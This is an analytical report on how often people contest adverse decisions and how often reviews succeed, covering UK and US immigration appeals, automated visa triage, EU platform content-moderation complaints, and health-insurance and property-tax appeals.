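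The wait for an asylum appeal has grown because the Home Office decided more claims and refused more of them. Its own backlog fell from just under 125,000 to about 64,000 during 2025, but refusals rose from 46,000 to about 80,000, according to Migration Observatory's *Asylum hotel numbers remain high as asylum processing cuts one backlog*. Pending asylum appeals rose from 19,459 at the end of 2023 to 80,333 at the end of 2025. Across all types of immigration appeal, the tribunal had 156,000 open cases in June 2026, 48% more than a year earlier. Asylum appeals that ended in spring 2026 took an average of 72 weeks.

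The tribunal closed 17,000 immigration appeals in the same quarter, 30% more than a year before, but judges decided only 45% of them. The tribunal struck out 17% because nobody had paid the fee, up from 9% a year earlier, and no one examined whether the refusals being appealed in those cases were right. The government has introduced a 24-week timetable for some asylum appeals, and it told LBC that it is replacing a "broken appeals system" to end delays and repeat applications.

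### When the Home Office reviews itself

The Immigration Act 2014 replaced tribunal appeals with administrative review for most work and study applications. The applicant pays £80, and a different official checks the original decision for casework errors, usually without considering new evidence.

Under the old system, applicants won about half of such appeals. In 2015–16, the first full year of administrative review, reviewers changed roughly 8% of the decisions that applicants inside Britain contested, and the following year they changed between 3% and 4%. The original decisions are unlikely to have improved that much. Judges could hear new evidence but reviewers mostly could not, so some people who would have won on appeal presumably had to apply again or leave.

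The EU Settlement Scheme shows how much the reviewer's instructions matter. It also offered administrative review until October 2023, again run by the same department and without an independent judge. But applicants could send new evidence, and the government wanted officials to help eligible people qualify. In the scheme's first months, reviewers changed close to 90% of the contested decisions. Many applicants had received temporary status and wanted permanent status, which they could often get by documenting a few more months of residence.

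People refused under the scheme can now challenge the decision only by appealing to the tribunal. Judges allowed 26% of the free movement appeals, which include appeals under the scheme, that they decided in April to June 2026. There appear to be no regularly published figures comparing requests for administrative review with refusals, so the request rate for work and study visas is unknown.

### Where software sorts the applications

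Immigration authorities mostly use software to choose which cases to examine more closely, and leave any refusal to an official. From 2015 to 2020, for example, the Home Office ran visa applications through a tool that rated each one green, amber or red, partly by nationality. Officials gave red applications more scrutiny. Past refusals helped determine which nationalities counted as risky, so a high refusal rate could lead to more scrutiny and then more refusals. Officials gave applicants a decision and reasons, but did not tell them their colour rating. The Home Office dropped the tool in August 2020 after campaigners challenged it in court.

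An administrative review could hardly have exposed that problem. The reviewer would have checked whether the official had applied the visa rules correctly to one application, and might well have found that they had. To find the bias, someone would have had to compare red applications with similar green ones, including those that officials approved.

The EU Settlement Scheme used automation more openly. Software checked an applicant's National Insurance number against tax and benefit records for enough years of residence. Applicants saw the result and, if the records fell short, could upload other evidence, such as bank statements. People who had worked without interruption had little to do, while carers and others with patchy records had to find documents. The check was much easier to contest than a risk score because applicants knew the result and what would change it.

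A newer Home Office tool recommends which people immigration enforcement staff should deal with first. According to documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, officials must give a written explanation if they reject a recommendation, but not if they accept it. This makes accepting easier. The people affected receive no specific notice that software was used in their case.

Canada has used software to sort visitor visa applications since 2018. The software can confirm that a straightforward applicant meets the main requirements, and an officer then checks for matters such as security risks. It sends all other applications to officers for a full decision and can't refuse anyone. The government publishes general assessments of the system, but a refusal letter doesn't normally explain how the software sorted that application. In a 2023 case about a different tool, which displays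 applications to officers in bulk, the Federal Court rejected a complaint about artificial intelligence because an officer had made the decision.

These arrangements would rarely trigger a right limited to solely automated decisions. As with benefit checks, the applicant can contest a refusal but not the extra scrutiny that came before it.

### How much difference a lawyer makes

People facing deportation from the United States may hire a lawyer, but the government generally doesn't have to provide one. Eagly and Shafer (2015), in *A National Study of Access to Counsel in Immigration Court*, analysed 1.2 million cases that immigration judges decided between 2007 and 2012. They counted someone as represented if a lawyer appeared at any point before the decision. Only 37% of people had a lawyer, and 14% of those in detention did.

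Among detained people, 21% of those with a lawyer succeeded in staying, compared with 2% of those without. Success meant that the judge ended the case or granted protection, such as asylum. After adjusting for differences between cases, the study found that having a lawyer was associated with 15 times higher odds of applying for protection and five and a half times higher odds of obtaining it. These figures compare odds, not probabilities, so they look larger than the difference in people's chances.

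The study covers first hearings, which the government starts, rather than reviews that people request. It is still relevant because people in these hearings have to ask for protection, and 97% of detained people without a lawyer never did. Some had no claim to make, but others may not have known they had one.

Eagly and Shafer warn that the figures don't prove that lawyers caused the better results. Lawyers may choose cases they can win, and people with strong claims may try harder to find a lawyer. Among detained people, 14% had a lawyer, and 21% of them succeeded, compared with 2% of those without one. This means about 63% of the successful detained people had a lawyer. If lawyers had no effect, they would have had to find nearly two-thirds of the winning cases while taking only one case in seven. Careful screening could achieve some of that, but probably not all.

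*Access to Counsel in Immigration Court, Revisited* (Eagly, Shafer and Moulton, 2025), an update covering 2013 to 2024, found that 52% of people had a lawyer, and that 64% of those succeeded, compared with 14% of those without one. Success rates rose for both groups, largely because the government and judges dropped more cases. Among represented people who had never been detained and who applied for protection, the share who received it fell from 63% to 51%. The fall is consistent with lawyers now taking weaker cases, although the government had also made asylum harder to get.

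The best evidence on lawyers' effect comes from programmes that accept clients without judging the strength of their cases. New York City began one for detained immigrants in 2013. The Vera Institute of Justice, which supports such programmes, estimated in 2017 that 48% of the programme's clients would succeed, compared with 4% of unrepresented people at the same court before it began. The 48% includes predictions for unfinished cases, and the 4% is too low a baseline because it leaves out people who had found their own lawyers. Even so, lawyers' choice of cases would not easily explain a gap this large. Philippine Daily Mirror's *Study Finds Legal Representation Dramatically Increases Chances of Deportation Relief* describes a later three-year Vera evaluation that also supports representation for everyone.

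Lawyers are short of time. The average number of new cases per active representative rose from 11 in 2012 to 52 in 2024, and one lawyer took on 5,574 in 2024. Over the same period, the share of people with pending cases who had a lawyer fell from 47% to 31%.

### The Board of Immigration Appeals in 2002

A person who loses before an American immigration judge can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals. The judges and the Board both belong to the Justice Department, so this is formally an internal review. A federal appeals court can then review the Board's decision.

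New appeals and motions to the Board grew from fewer than 3,000 in 1984 to more than 28,000 in 1998. Three-member panels had decided most cases, but in 1999 the department began letting a single member uphold some judges' decisions without giving reasons, a procedure called *affirmance without opinion*. The member certifies that the result was correct and that any errors made no difference. In 2002 the department made single-member review the norm and required affirmance without opinion in every case that met the criteria. It also cut the Board from 23 positions to 11.

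Output rose sharply, and by 2004 the Board had cleared a large part of its backlog. But appeals succeeded less often. A 2003 study by the law firm Dorsey & Whitney for the American Bar Association found that the Board had ruled for the immigrant in about one case in four before the change and one in ten afterwards. The Board may have cleared the weakest old appeals first, which would explain some of the fall. But the immigration judges' decisions can't have improved that quickly, so members were probably also missing errors that a panel would have caught, though outsiders can't check this when an order gives no reasons.

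Much of the work then moved to the federal courts, which received fewer than 2,000 petitions against Board decisions in 2001 and about 12,000 in 2005. John Palmer, Stephen Yale-Loehr and Elizabeth Cronin found that the share of Board decisions that people took to court had risen from about 5% to 25%. The Board was also deciding more cases, but this contributed less to the increase in petitions than the higher rate of court challenges. People may have lost confidence in the Board or wanted the extra time in the country.

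In 2005 the federal appeals court in Chicago noted that it had reversed the Board, wholly or partly, in 40% of the 136 petitions it had recently decided on the merits, compared with 18% of other civil cases in which the government was defending an earlier win. The petitions were not a random sample of the Board's work, but the comparison suggests that single Board members were approving many weak decisions.

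Even the gain in speed was smaller than it looked. The official average for single-member appeals was 54 days, but the department's inspector general found in 2012 that this count started late in the process and that the full time was 372 days.

### Dismissal by default in 2026

The backlog later returned, with pending appeals rising from 37,285 in 2015 to 202,946 in 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026). The department nevertheless cut the Board from 28 positions to 15 in April 2025, arguing that extra members had not led to more decisions. In the first quarter of the 2025 fiscal year, 28 members completed 8,405 cases, about 300 each. In the last quarter, between 16 and 19 members, including temporary ones, completed 11,473, or at least 600 each, so the average time available for a case had halved.

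Congress also raised the appeal fee from $110 to $900 in 2025. People who can't afford it can ask for a waiver. The department says the increase has not noticeably reduced the number of appeals so far.

In February 2026 the department issued a rule that would make dismissal the normal result of an appeal. A single member would dismiss each appeal unless a majority of the permanent members voted within 10 days of its filing to consider it. The rule would also cut the time for filing most appeals from 30 days to 10.

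On 8 March, the day before the rule was to take effect, a federal judge struck down these parts of it. The judge held in *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026) that the department should have consulted the public first, but did not decide whether the changes were otherwise lawful. The department considered the comments it had received and published a final version on 17 November, which takes effect on 17 December 2026. NoticeWatch's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026) describes its changes from the earlier version as minor.

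People whose asylum claims failed on the merits still have 30 days to appeal, because Congress wrote that period into law. The February version did not keep the 30 days for people whom a judge found barred from asylum, for instance because they applied more than a year after arriving. On 23 November the Board also ruled that it can't extend the deadline, even in extraordinary circumstances. Navarro (2026), in *U.S. Revokes Key Protection for Immigration Appeals, Shortens Deadline to 10 Days*, notes that the department had cited such extensions as a safeguard six days earlier. A detained person whose mail arrives late could now lose the appeal for that reason alone.

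The department's main reasons for the change are that the Board can't keep up, people use appeals to delay removal, and almost all appeals fail. It says the Board upheld only 123 of 55,065 appeals on the merits, or 0.2%, in the two years to September 2025. It also says a quick dismissal lets people go to a federal court without waiting for years.

The 0.2% is a poor measure of how many decisions were wrong. It apparently leaves out cases that the Board sent back to the immigration judge, a common way to correct a mistake. The department says the Board sends cases back for many reasons, such as updating a background check, but doesn't say how often the reason was an error.

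Opponents say the Board would dismiss appeals without a complete record. The American Immigration Lawyers Association and the American Immigration Council also argued in their comments on the rule that it would pass errors and cases on to the federal courts (AILA (2026)). EconoTimes' *US Cuts Deportation Appeal Deadline to 10 Days, Raising Fairness Concerns* (2026) reports that a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also criticized the rule, saying it denies people a fair hearing.

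The critics have the better argument about the federal courts. The department expects no significant increase in petitions, partly because courts could never review the cases that immigrants won at the Board. But under the new rule, the Board may dismiss appeals that immigrants would have won, leaving them with removal orders they can challenge in court. Experience after 2002 also suggests that more people will go to court when the Board reviews cases less closely. Federal courts can't fully replace the Board's review, because the law bars them from reviewing many decisions that depend on a judge's discretion. If the Board dismisses an appeal against one of those decisions, the decision may never be checked.

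## Content moderation on large platforms

Unlike immigration authorities, large online platforms let software make many adverse decisions itself, such as removing posts, delisting products and closing accounts. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to report how many decisions they made, how many people complained and how often complaints succeeded. Among the fields with usable figures, content moderation comes closest to AI making decisions at scale. Less is usually at stake than in an asylum claim, though people whose accounts are closed can lose an income or years of photographs.

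### How many decisions software makes

Platforms must file a record of each moderation decision in the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*, which showed 3.71 billion decisions by 365 platforms over a recent 180-day period, 42% of them fully automated. Most of these decisions probably concern goods for sale. Maynard's independent analysis of the database, *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, finds that Google Shopping alone delists hundreds of millions of products a month. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports that eight of the largest social media platforms filed 630 million records in the second half of 2025.

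The 42% is unreliable because each platform labels its own decisions. TikTok labelled 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram labelled none that way, although their owner, Meta, describes heavy use of full automation in its separate transparency reports. X labelled nearly all its decisions as manual, yet dated practically all of them to the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. YouTube's own report also lists about 30 million cases in which it enforced its rules on users' content that no one had reported, while the database contains 170,000.

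Over about two years, users challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Dividing these complaints by the 3.71 billion recorded decisions wouldn't show how often users request review, because those decisions cover only six months.

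### What Article 20 requires

Suppose Facebook's software removes a photograph for nudity and the woman who posted it disagrees. Under Article 20 she can complain to the platform, which must handle the complaint promptly, carefully and without being arbitrary. If she is right, it must restore the photograph without undue delay. Either way, it must give her reasons and tell her about the outside bodies that can settle the dispute. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up.

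The rule against deciding complaints by automated means alone doesn't guarantee that a person will consider each one afresh. Software could propose an answer for an employee to approve. As with a lender's clerk who clicks "confirm", the question is whether that approval counts as meaningful involvement.

Platforms disclose little about who or what handles complaints. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists about 10.5 million complaints for the first half of 2025, or roughly 58,000 a day, including some about advertising on Instagram. The median decision on Facebook and Instagram took 0.9 hours. Meta states that people process all legal notices about illegal content, but its section on complaints doesn't give the share that a person read. The median time doesn't settle this, because either software or a moderator taking a quick look could decide a complaint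 within an hour.

The reviewer also works mainly from the platform's rules. The European Commission found that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' terms and conditions. A complaint can therefore correct a decision that misapplied a rule, but a user who objects to the rule itself will normally lose.

### Request rates on Facebook

Meta's report for Facebook supports an estimate of the request rate because it counts removals and complaints over the same six months and by the same type of violation. The match isn't perfect, since some complaints and restorations relate to earlier removals. The table gives rates calculated from Meta's counts.

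| Removed from Facebook, January–June 2025 | Removed by automated means | Complaints as a share of removals | Complaints that led to restoration | Restorations as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Fraud and deception | 54% | 24% | 54% | 12.8% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 23% | 17% | 4.0% |
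| Violence and incitement | 11% | 18% | 16% | 2.8% |
| Spam | 99% | 3.6% | 27% | 1.0% |
| All ordinary posts and comments | 81% | 9.5% | 35% | 3.3% |
| Whole accounts | 97% | 3.5% | 23% | 0.8% |

Users complained less often about losing an account than about losing a post, even though losing an account would seem to matter more. This is probably because most of the 109 million closed accounts were fake, and someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to contest each closure. Spammers probably have little reason to contest each removed post either, so neither rate shows how often wronged users complain.

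The request rate is between 14% and 24% for nudity, fraud, hateful conduct, bullying and violence, where more of the users are presumably real people. That is higher than the 11.5% for denials in Medicare Advantage, although a deleted post matters far less than a refused operation. Complaining to a platform takes much less effort than appealing to an insurer, so effort may influence the request rate as much as the stakes do.

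These figures also help show whether reviewers will overrule software, which the data on benefits, insurance and immigration could not. Meta reports 14 types of violation for ordinary posts. The share of complaints that led to restoration ranged from 27% to 94% in the seven types where software made more than 70% of the removals, and from 12% to 22% in the four where it made fewer than half. Whether people or software review these complaints, the reviews do not simply confirm the original decisions.

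The software isn't necessarily several times worse than the human moderators. The types of violation differ, and a moderator may find it easier to see that a photograph contains no nudity than to decide whether an insult amounts to bullying. Reviewers may also be more reluctant to overrule a colleague than a program. Meta doesn't separate complaints about automated removals from the rest, so the two can't be compared within each type of violation.

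### Whether reversals change the system

Meta says it uses appeals to check its moderation software, a practice that most other organisations, in this field and elsewhere, have not documented. After launching an automated tool, it monitors how many people appeal and how often they win. If the numbers look abnormal, engineers may investigate. One kind of tool compares new posts with a list of content that Meta has already judged to break its rules. Staff can recheck a suspicious entry on that list. Removing a mistaken entry should stop the tool from deleting further copies, so a few successful appeals could protect many people who never appealed.

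Appeals may not reveal a faulty tool if it wrongly removes posts by people who seldom appeal. Meta also audits random samples of decisions, which could catch such a fault. But the only accuracy figure it gives for its automation as a whole is an "overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later reversed, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. Meta acknowledges that some restored content broke the rules and that some mistakes never get corrected.

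For ordinary Facebook posts, the overturn rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with Italian at 23.1% and English at 10.7%. The software may make more mistakes in Italian than in Slovenian, or Italian speakers may complain more. Meta would have to publish its random audit results by language to show which explanation is right.

Social Media Today reports that, according to TikTok, 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 were confirmed as correct. TikTok took 259 million actions on its own initiative in that period, so a 2.4% error rate would mean about 6.2 million mistakes. But it reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints. Some of those decisions may have been older, made by people, or decisions to leave content up, so the figures don't necessarily conflict. They would also fit if TikTok counted every decision that nobody had overturned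 as accurate, which is the flattering measure described earlier.

### Comparing platforms

In the second half of 2025, very large platforms had to use a common reporting template for the first time. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026), the template makes platforms easier to compare. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles what the platforms reported about complaints.

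| Platform, July–December 2025 | Complaints | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not reported |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46% |
| Facebook and Instagram together | 15.3 million | 36% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 10% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 94% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 12% |

Together, the platforms that disclosed outcomes reversed their decisions in 39% of 45.3 million complaints. Google Search did not disclose outcomes, and including it would lower the rate to 28% if it had reversed none of its decisions.

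The spread from 10% to 94% is too wide to reflect the quality of the original decisions alone. A seller on a shopping site can often add a missing detail to a listing and ask the site to restore it. The site may record this as a reversal even though its first decision was right, but a user whose video broke YouTube's rules usually has nothing to add.

A platform's reversal rate also depends on who complains. On Facebook, 35% of complaints about removed posts succeeded in the first half of 2025, compared with 10% of complaints from people who wanted someone else's post taken down. The combined rate was 23%. Two platforms with identical moderation could therefore publish quite different reversal rates if one receives a larger share of its complaints from people who report content.

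Platforms also differ in what they treat as a valid complaint. Automattic's *Report Appeals* shows that Tumblr, which Automattic owns, received 161 appeals from people whose reports it had turned down. Tumblr classed 159 as invalid and rejected the other two. An outsider can't tell whether these people misunderstood the form or Tumblr defined a valid appeal very narrowly. On other platforms, some complaints never led to a decision, for example because the user withdrew them.

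The DSA lets platforms temporarily stop handling complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. By Maynard's count, YouTube imposed 1.5 million such suspensions in six months, over 90% of the total for all very large platforms. Its users may submit an unusual number of unfounded complaints, or YouTube may be unusually quick to judge complaints manifestly unfounded. Either could also help explain YouTube's low reversal rate, but only the second would mean that YouTube was shutting out people with good cases.

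### Appeals outside the platform

A user can take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform, but hardly anyone does. These bodies received 14,989 disputes about very large platforms in the second half of 2025, or one for every 3,000 complaints for which the platforms reported an outcome.

One of these bodies is Appeals Centre Europe, which covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. It began with a grant from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board, according to Tech Policy Press (2025). Users pay nothing to submit a dispute. The centre asks the platform for the content and then decides whether the platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account. A decision takes 65 days on average.

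Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 records more than 24,000 disputes. About 12,400 were eligible, meaning that they fell within the centre's scope and came with enough information. It made 10,285 decisions:

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The platform sent no content and the user won by default | 7,378 | 72% |
| The centre reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
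| The centre reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |

The centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the 2,907 cases where it reviewed the content. About three-quarters of those cases concerned posts that platforms had left up, and the centre disagreed in 63% of them. It disagreed in 52% of the nearly 600 cases where a platform had removed someone's content, and in 35% of a much smaller number of account suspensions.

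Organisations brought many of the cases about posts left up. Three groups that campaign against hate speech supplied more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, and the centre sided with them in 68%. These groups know the rules and can choose clear violations, so their results are a poor guide to how often platforms wrongly leave up posts that ordinary users report.

Users won 88% of the centre's decisions, including defaults. Similar figures for the whole sector should be read with the same caution. Maynard found that 85.5% of out-of-court decisions in the second half of 2025 went against platforms, while the European Commission put the share at 52% for disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half. Defaults may explain some of the gap, since moderation is unlikely to have worsened that much in six months. The first-half figure may leave out defaults, and the centre only began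 accepting account suspensions, the source of most of its defaults, in June 2025.

### What a default win is worth

People asked the centre to review more than 14,000 account suspensions between June 2025 and March 2026. More than 5,000 requests were eligible, but the centre decided fewer than 150 of them on the content. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of the more than 4,600 eligible cases about Facebook and Instagram.

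A typical user who appeals a suspension to Appeals Centre Europe fills in a form and waits while the centre asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. If nothing arrives within 30 days, the centre may decide in the user's favour and inform both sides. The decision doesn't bind the platform, so the account can stay closed. It also doesn't establish whether the suspension was wrong, so the platform has no identified error to correct. The centre says it hears from frustrated users every week.

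If the centre had reviewed the roughly 5,000 suspensions that ended in default and reversed 35% of them, about 1,750 users would have received a reasoned decision in their favour and the rest would have lost. This estimate is rough because the 35% rate comes from the few cases in which platforms sent the content, and those may not be typical.

The platforms give several reasons for not sending content. They sometimes say they can't find it, even when the user has supplied the agreed details, or argue that suspensions for repeated violations fall outside the law. *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reports that YouTube initially withheld user data, saying the centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards. The two later signed an agreement and YouTube began sending content.

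A more basic problem may also be that most of the eligible suspensions were for breaking rules about accounts rather than posts. If software closes an account because its pattern of activity resembles that of a fake one, there may be no single post to send to an outside reviewer. The reviewer would need to see the signals the software used and what they were supposed to indicate. The same difficulty would arise with any automated decision that combines many weak signals.

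A default still has some value. The DSA makes a platform that loses a dispute pay the settlement body's fees, presumably including when it loses by default. Thousands of defaults also give regulators evidence about whether platforms are meeting their duty to engage with these bodies in good faith. Regulators, platforms and settlement bodies are now discussing common standards for sharing content. But those benefits may come long after a user has given up on the account.

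Platforms often fail to act even when someone wins a dispute and the decision gives reasons. The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the disputes from the three campaign groups and knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. In March 2026 it reviewed 20 racist comments posted on Instagram around a Champions League football match and found that all 20 broke Meta's rules, yet several stayed online. Some individuals had more success, including a Czech photographer who submitted a dispute in December 2025 after Facebook removed his or her picture. Meta restored it the following March.

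Platforms don't consistently report how many of a non-binding body's decisions they carry out, which is the figure that matters to the individual. Without it, the body's reversal rate shows how often its reviewers disagreed with the platform, not how often people got a post or an account back.

### The Oversight Board

Meta created and funded the Oversight Board to hear appeals from users who have exhausted the company's internal review. The board chooses which cases to hear, and its rulings on individual posts bind Meta. By the end of 2021 it had received more than a million appeals and decided 20 cases, so an individual user had practically no chance of a ruling.

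The early appeals came disproportionately from rich countries. Nearly half were from the United States and Canada, while sub-Saharan Africa and Central and South Asia each accounted for only about 2%. The Board said it had reason to believe that users in those regions had more problems with Meta's platforms. If it had chosen cases in proportion to appeals, it would have largely missed the regions where it suspected moderation was worst.

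The Board's main influence comes from policy recommendations, which Meta must answer but doesn't have to follow. Meta had responded to 326 of them by the end of 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. The Board's own five-year review, summarised in *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025), put the share that Meta had implemented at 75%. That figure counts a minor help-page change the same as a new rule that affects millions of posts.

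The Board measured a 29% rise in Instagram posts containing the Iranian protest slogan "marg bar Khamenei" (literally "death to Khamenei") after it ruled on a case about protest content. The increase is consistent with Meta leaving up posts that it would previously have removed, including posts by people who would never have appealed. It could also partly reflect more people using the slogan.

The Board planned to start reviewing account decisions in 2026, beginning with a pilot. It would still decide only a few cases, but if Meta shows it the evidence behind a suspension, the Board could examine the kind of decision that Appeals Centre Europe has mostly been unable to review. This might reveal a fault in how Meta detects fake accounts, and correcting it could help far more people than those whose cases the Board hears.

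## Who asks for review and who does not

People with less money often contest fewer of the decisions that go against them. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, homeowners in the richest neighbourhoods challenge their property-tax valuations four times as often as those in the poorest. But the pattern isn't universal. Borrowers in majority-Black neighbourhoods dispute entries in their credit reports more often than borrowers in majority-white ones.

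Comparisons like these can mix up group differences in who receives adverse decisions, who contests them, and who wins. A group that contests little may have received few wrong decisions. Another may contest often and still be left with the most uncorrected errors because it started with more. Few studies measure all three differences, and hardly any determine which uncontested decisions were wrong.

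### Denied insurance claims

Three researchers have measured all three gaps for American health insurance claims. The denials they studied were refusals to pay for care that patients had already received, and the data don't show how many came from software.

Insurers denied 2.11% of preventive care claims from households with incomes under $30,000, compared with 1.02% from households with at least $100,000, according to *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* (Hoagland, Yu and Horný, 2024). The denial rate was 1.13% for non-Hispanic white patients, 2.04% for Black patients, 2.44% for Hispanic patients and 2.72% for Asian patients. Some of the gap comes from clinics' billing errors, which caused denials almost twice as often for patients with the least education as for those with the most.

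The same researchers then looked at what happened to 51,299 denied claims from privately insured adults between 2017 and 2019. They published the results in *Health Affairs* in 2025, and UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials* summarises them. The table combines the two studies.

| | Receives a denial | Contests it | Wins, if contested |
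|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer patients, compared with richer ones | More often | Less often | Less often |
| Minority patients, compared with white ones | More often | Less often | More often |
| Less educated patients, compared with more educated ones | More often | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Success rates differed only slightly by income. Families earning over $100,000 got 52% of denials reversed, apparently counting only those they contested, compared with 48% for families earning under $50,000, according to Health Exec's *Patients making under $50K are less likely to have claim denials reversed*.

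These figures suggest that appeals alone can't make up for unequal denials. Suppose patients in both income groups contested 10% of their denials. For every 10,000 claims, the poorer group would have 211 denials and win about 10 reversals, while the richer group would have 102 and win about 5. The poorer group would still have about twice as many denials. If everyone appealed and the reversal rates held, the ratio would still be above two. This calculation combines data from slightly different income brackets and types of care, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

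The paper gives two possible explanations for the result for minority patients. They may face more barriers, such as bias or having access only to clinics with few resources. Or they may contest only the denials that are plainly wrong, which would raise their success rate but leave many less obvious mistakes uncontested. A third possibility is that insurers wrongly denied more of their claims. Telling these explanations apart would require checking uncontested denials. Even when they won, Black and Hispanic patients saved less on average than white patients did.

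The income result is harder to explain by a selection effect. If poorer patients contested only their strongest cases, they should have won more often than richer patients, but they won less often. Perhaps their challenges had weaker paperwork, or more of their denials were correct.

Surprisingly, education made no difference, though more educated people presumably find it easier to read a denial letter and write an appeal. Horný suggests that poorer people lack jobs that let them spend hours on the phone, which would make time a bigger obstacle than understanding. But the claims data don't show who started each challenge, and it may not have been the patient. Horný told the university that the team first assumed patients drove the challenges, then realised that doctors' offices have their own reason to pursue an insurer, because one large company is easier to collect from than many patients.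 If billing offices started most of the challenges, the patient's schooling would hardly matter, and the income gap might be a gap between well-staffed and badly staffed clinics. Horný and Hoagland (2026) report in *Health Insurance Claim Denials* that providers never resubmit over two-thirds of denied claims, and that many lack the capacity to do so.

When a lender's software refuses someone, no billing office has a reason to appeal for them. Whether patients themselves appeal would be a better guide to what these applicants do, and observing that takes a survey.

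### What people say in surveys

For *Rationing by Inconvenience*, the political scientist Miranda Yaver (2024) surveyed 1,340 American adults about coverage denials and conducted 110 interviews with patients, doctors and former insurance executives. She found that less affluent people and those who underestimated how often patients win were significantly less likely to appeal. Among those who appealed, Black patients on Medicaid and people in worse health were less likely to succeed. The finding on Black patients seems to conflict with the study of denied claims, but that study covered private insurance, which has different rules from Medicaid.

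Another survey found little difference by income. *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers* (Gupta, 2024) reports that in 2023, 45% of insured adults who had received a medical bill they thought their insurance should cover said they had challenged it. The share was 46% in the lowest income group, 42% in the middle and 48% in the highest. Across racial groups, it ranged from 43% to 49%. The survey counted any attempt to contact the insurer or the doctor's office as a challenge. A phone call takes much less effort than a written appeal, so income may matter more as the procedure gets harder.

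Surveys also show much higher appeal rates than insurers' records do. In the same survey, 43% of people who had been denied care said that they or their doctor had appealed. Yet enrollees in individual-market plans appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, as Horný and Hoagland note. People probably remember a refused operation that they fought over better than a refused blood test, and patients may never learn of many denied claims. The surveys are therefore a poor guide to how often people request review, but they can still show why people who knew about a denial did not appeal.

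### Property-tax appeals

Property-tax appeals offer far larger samples than these surveys, and a statistical model largely sets the values under appeal. The Cook County Assessor's Office estimates what each home would sell for, using computer models, sales data and some inspections. The models often lack basic facts, such as a home's condition. An owner who disagrees can appeal to the assessor, whose analysts reconsider the value, and then file a free appeal with the Board of Review, a separate county agency.

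The Cook County Treasurer's *A Broken Property Tax Appeals System* (2025) covers more than two million appeals by homes and businesses from 2021 to 2023. The table shows its results for homes, grouped by the typical household income in the neighbourhood. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Median household income | Valuations appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Valuations reduced |
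|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 11.0% | 38.2% | 4.2% |
| $50,000–$74,999 | 19.4% | 35.7% | 6.9% |
| $75,000–$99,999 | 25.5% | 37.8% | 9.6% |
| $100,000–$149,999 | 35.3% | 40.1% | 14.2% |
| $150,000 or more | 45.7% | 43.6% | 19.9% |

Homes in the richest neighbourhoods were almost five times as likely to get a reduction, and nearly all of that gap comes from how often owners appealed. If owners in the poorest neighbourhoods had won as often as those in the richest, the share of their homes with reduced valuations would have risen from 4.2% to 4.8%. If they had instead appealed as often as those in the richest but won at their own rate, it would have risen to 17.4%. The 17.4% estimate is too high if the extra appeals would have been weaker, but only a large error would change the conclusion.

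Owners appealed 35.5% of valuations in majority-white neighbourhoods, 14.1% in majority-Latino ones and 10.9% in majority-Black ones. Large racial gaps remained among neighbourhoods with similar incomes.

Owners of the homes most likely to be overvalued were among the least likely to appeal. The 2021 reassessment lowered many initial valuations in poorer areas, which gave owners there less reason to appeal, but that can explain only part of their lower appeal rate. University of Chicago research cited in the treasurer's report found that in 2023 the county still valued cheaper homes at a higher percentage of their market price than expensive ones, although the gap had narrowed a great deal since 2018.

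Avenancio-Leon and Howard (2021) estimate in *The Assessment Gap* that, across the United States, an average minority homeowner's valuation is 5–6% higher relative to the market price than that of a white neighbour in the same small area. In Cook County's records, they found that minority owners were less likely to appeal, less likely to win when they did, and got smaller reductions when they won. Most assessors probably don't know the owner's race, but unequal appeals can create a racial gap even where the model treats two neighbours identically.

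Not appealing also has an unusual cost here, because local agencies mostly collect a fixed total. When one owner's valuation falls, the others pay more. After all the appeals by homeowners and businesses, tax bills were 9.8% higher in the poorest neighbourhoods and 5.2% higher in the richest. A refused loan applicant doesn't normally lose anything when another applicant's appeal succeeds.

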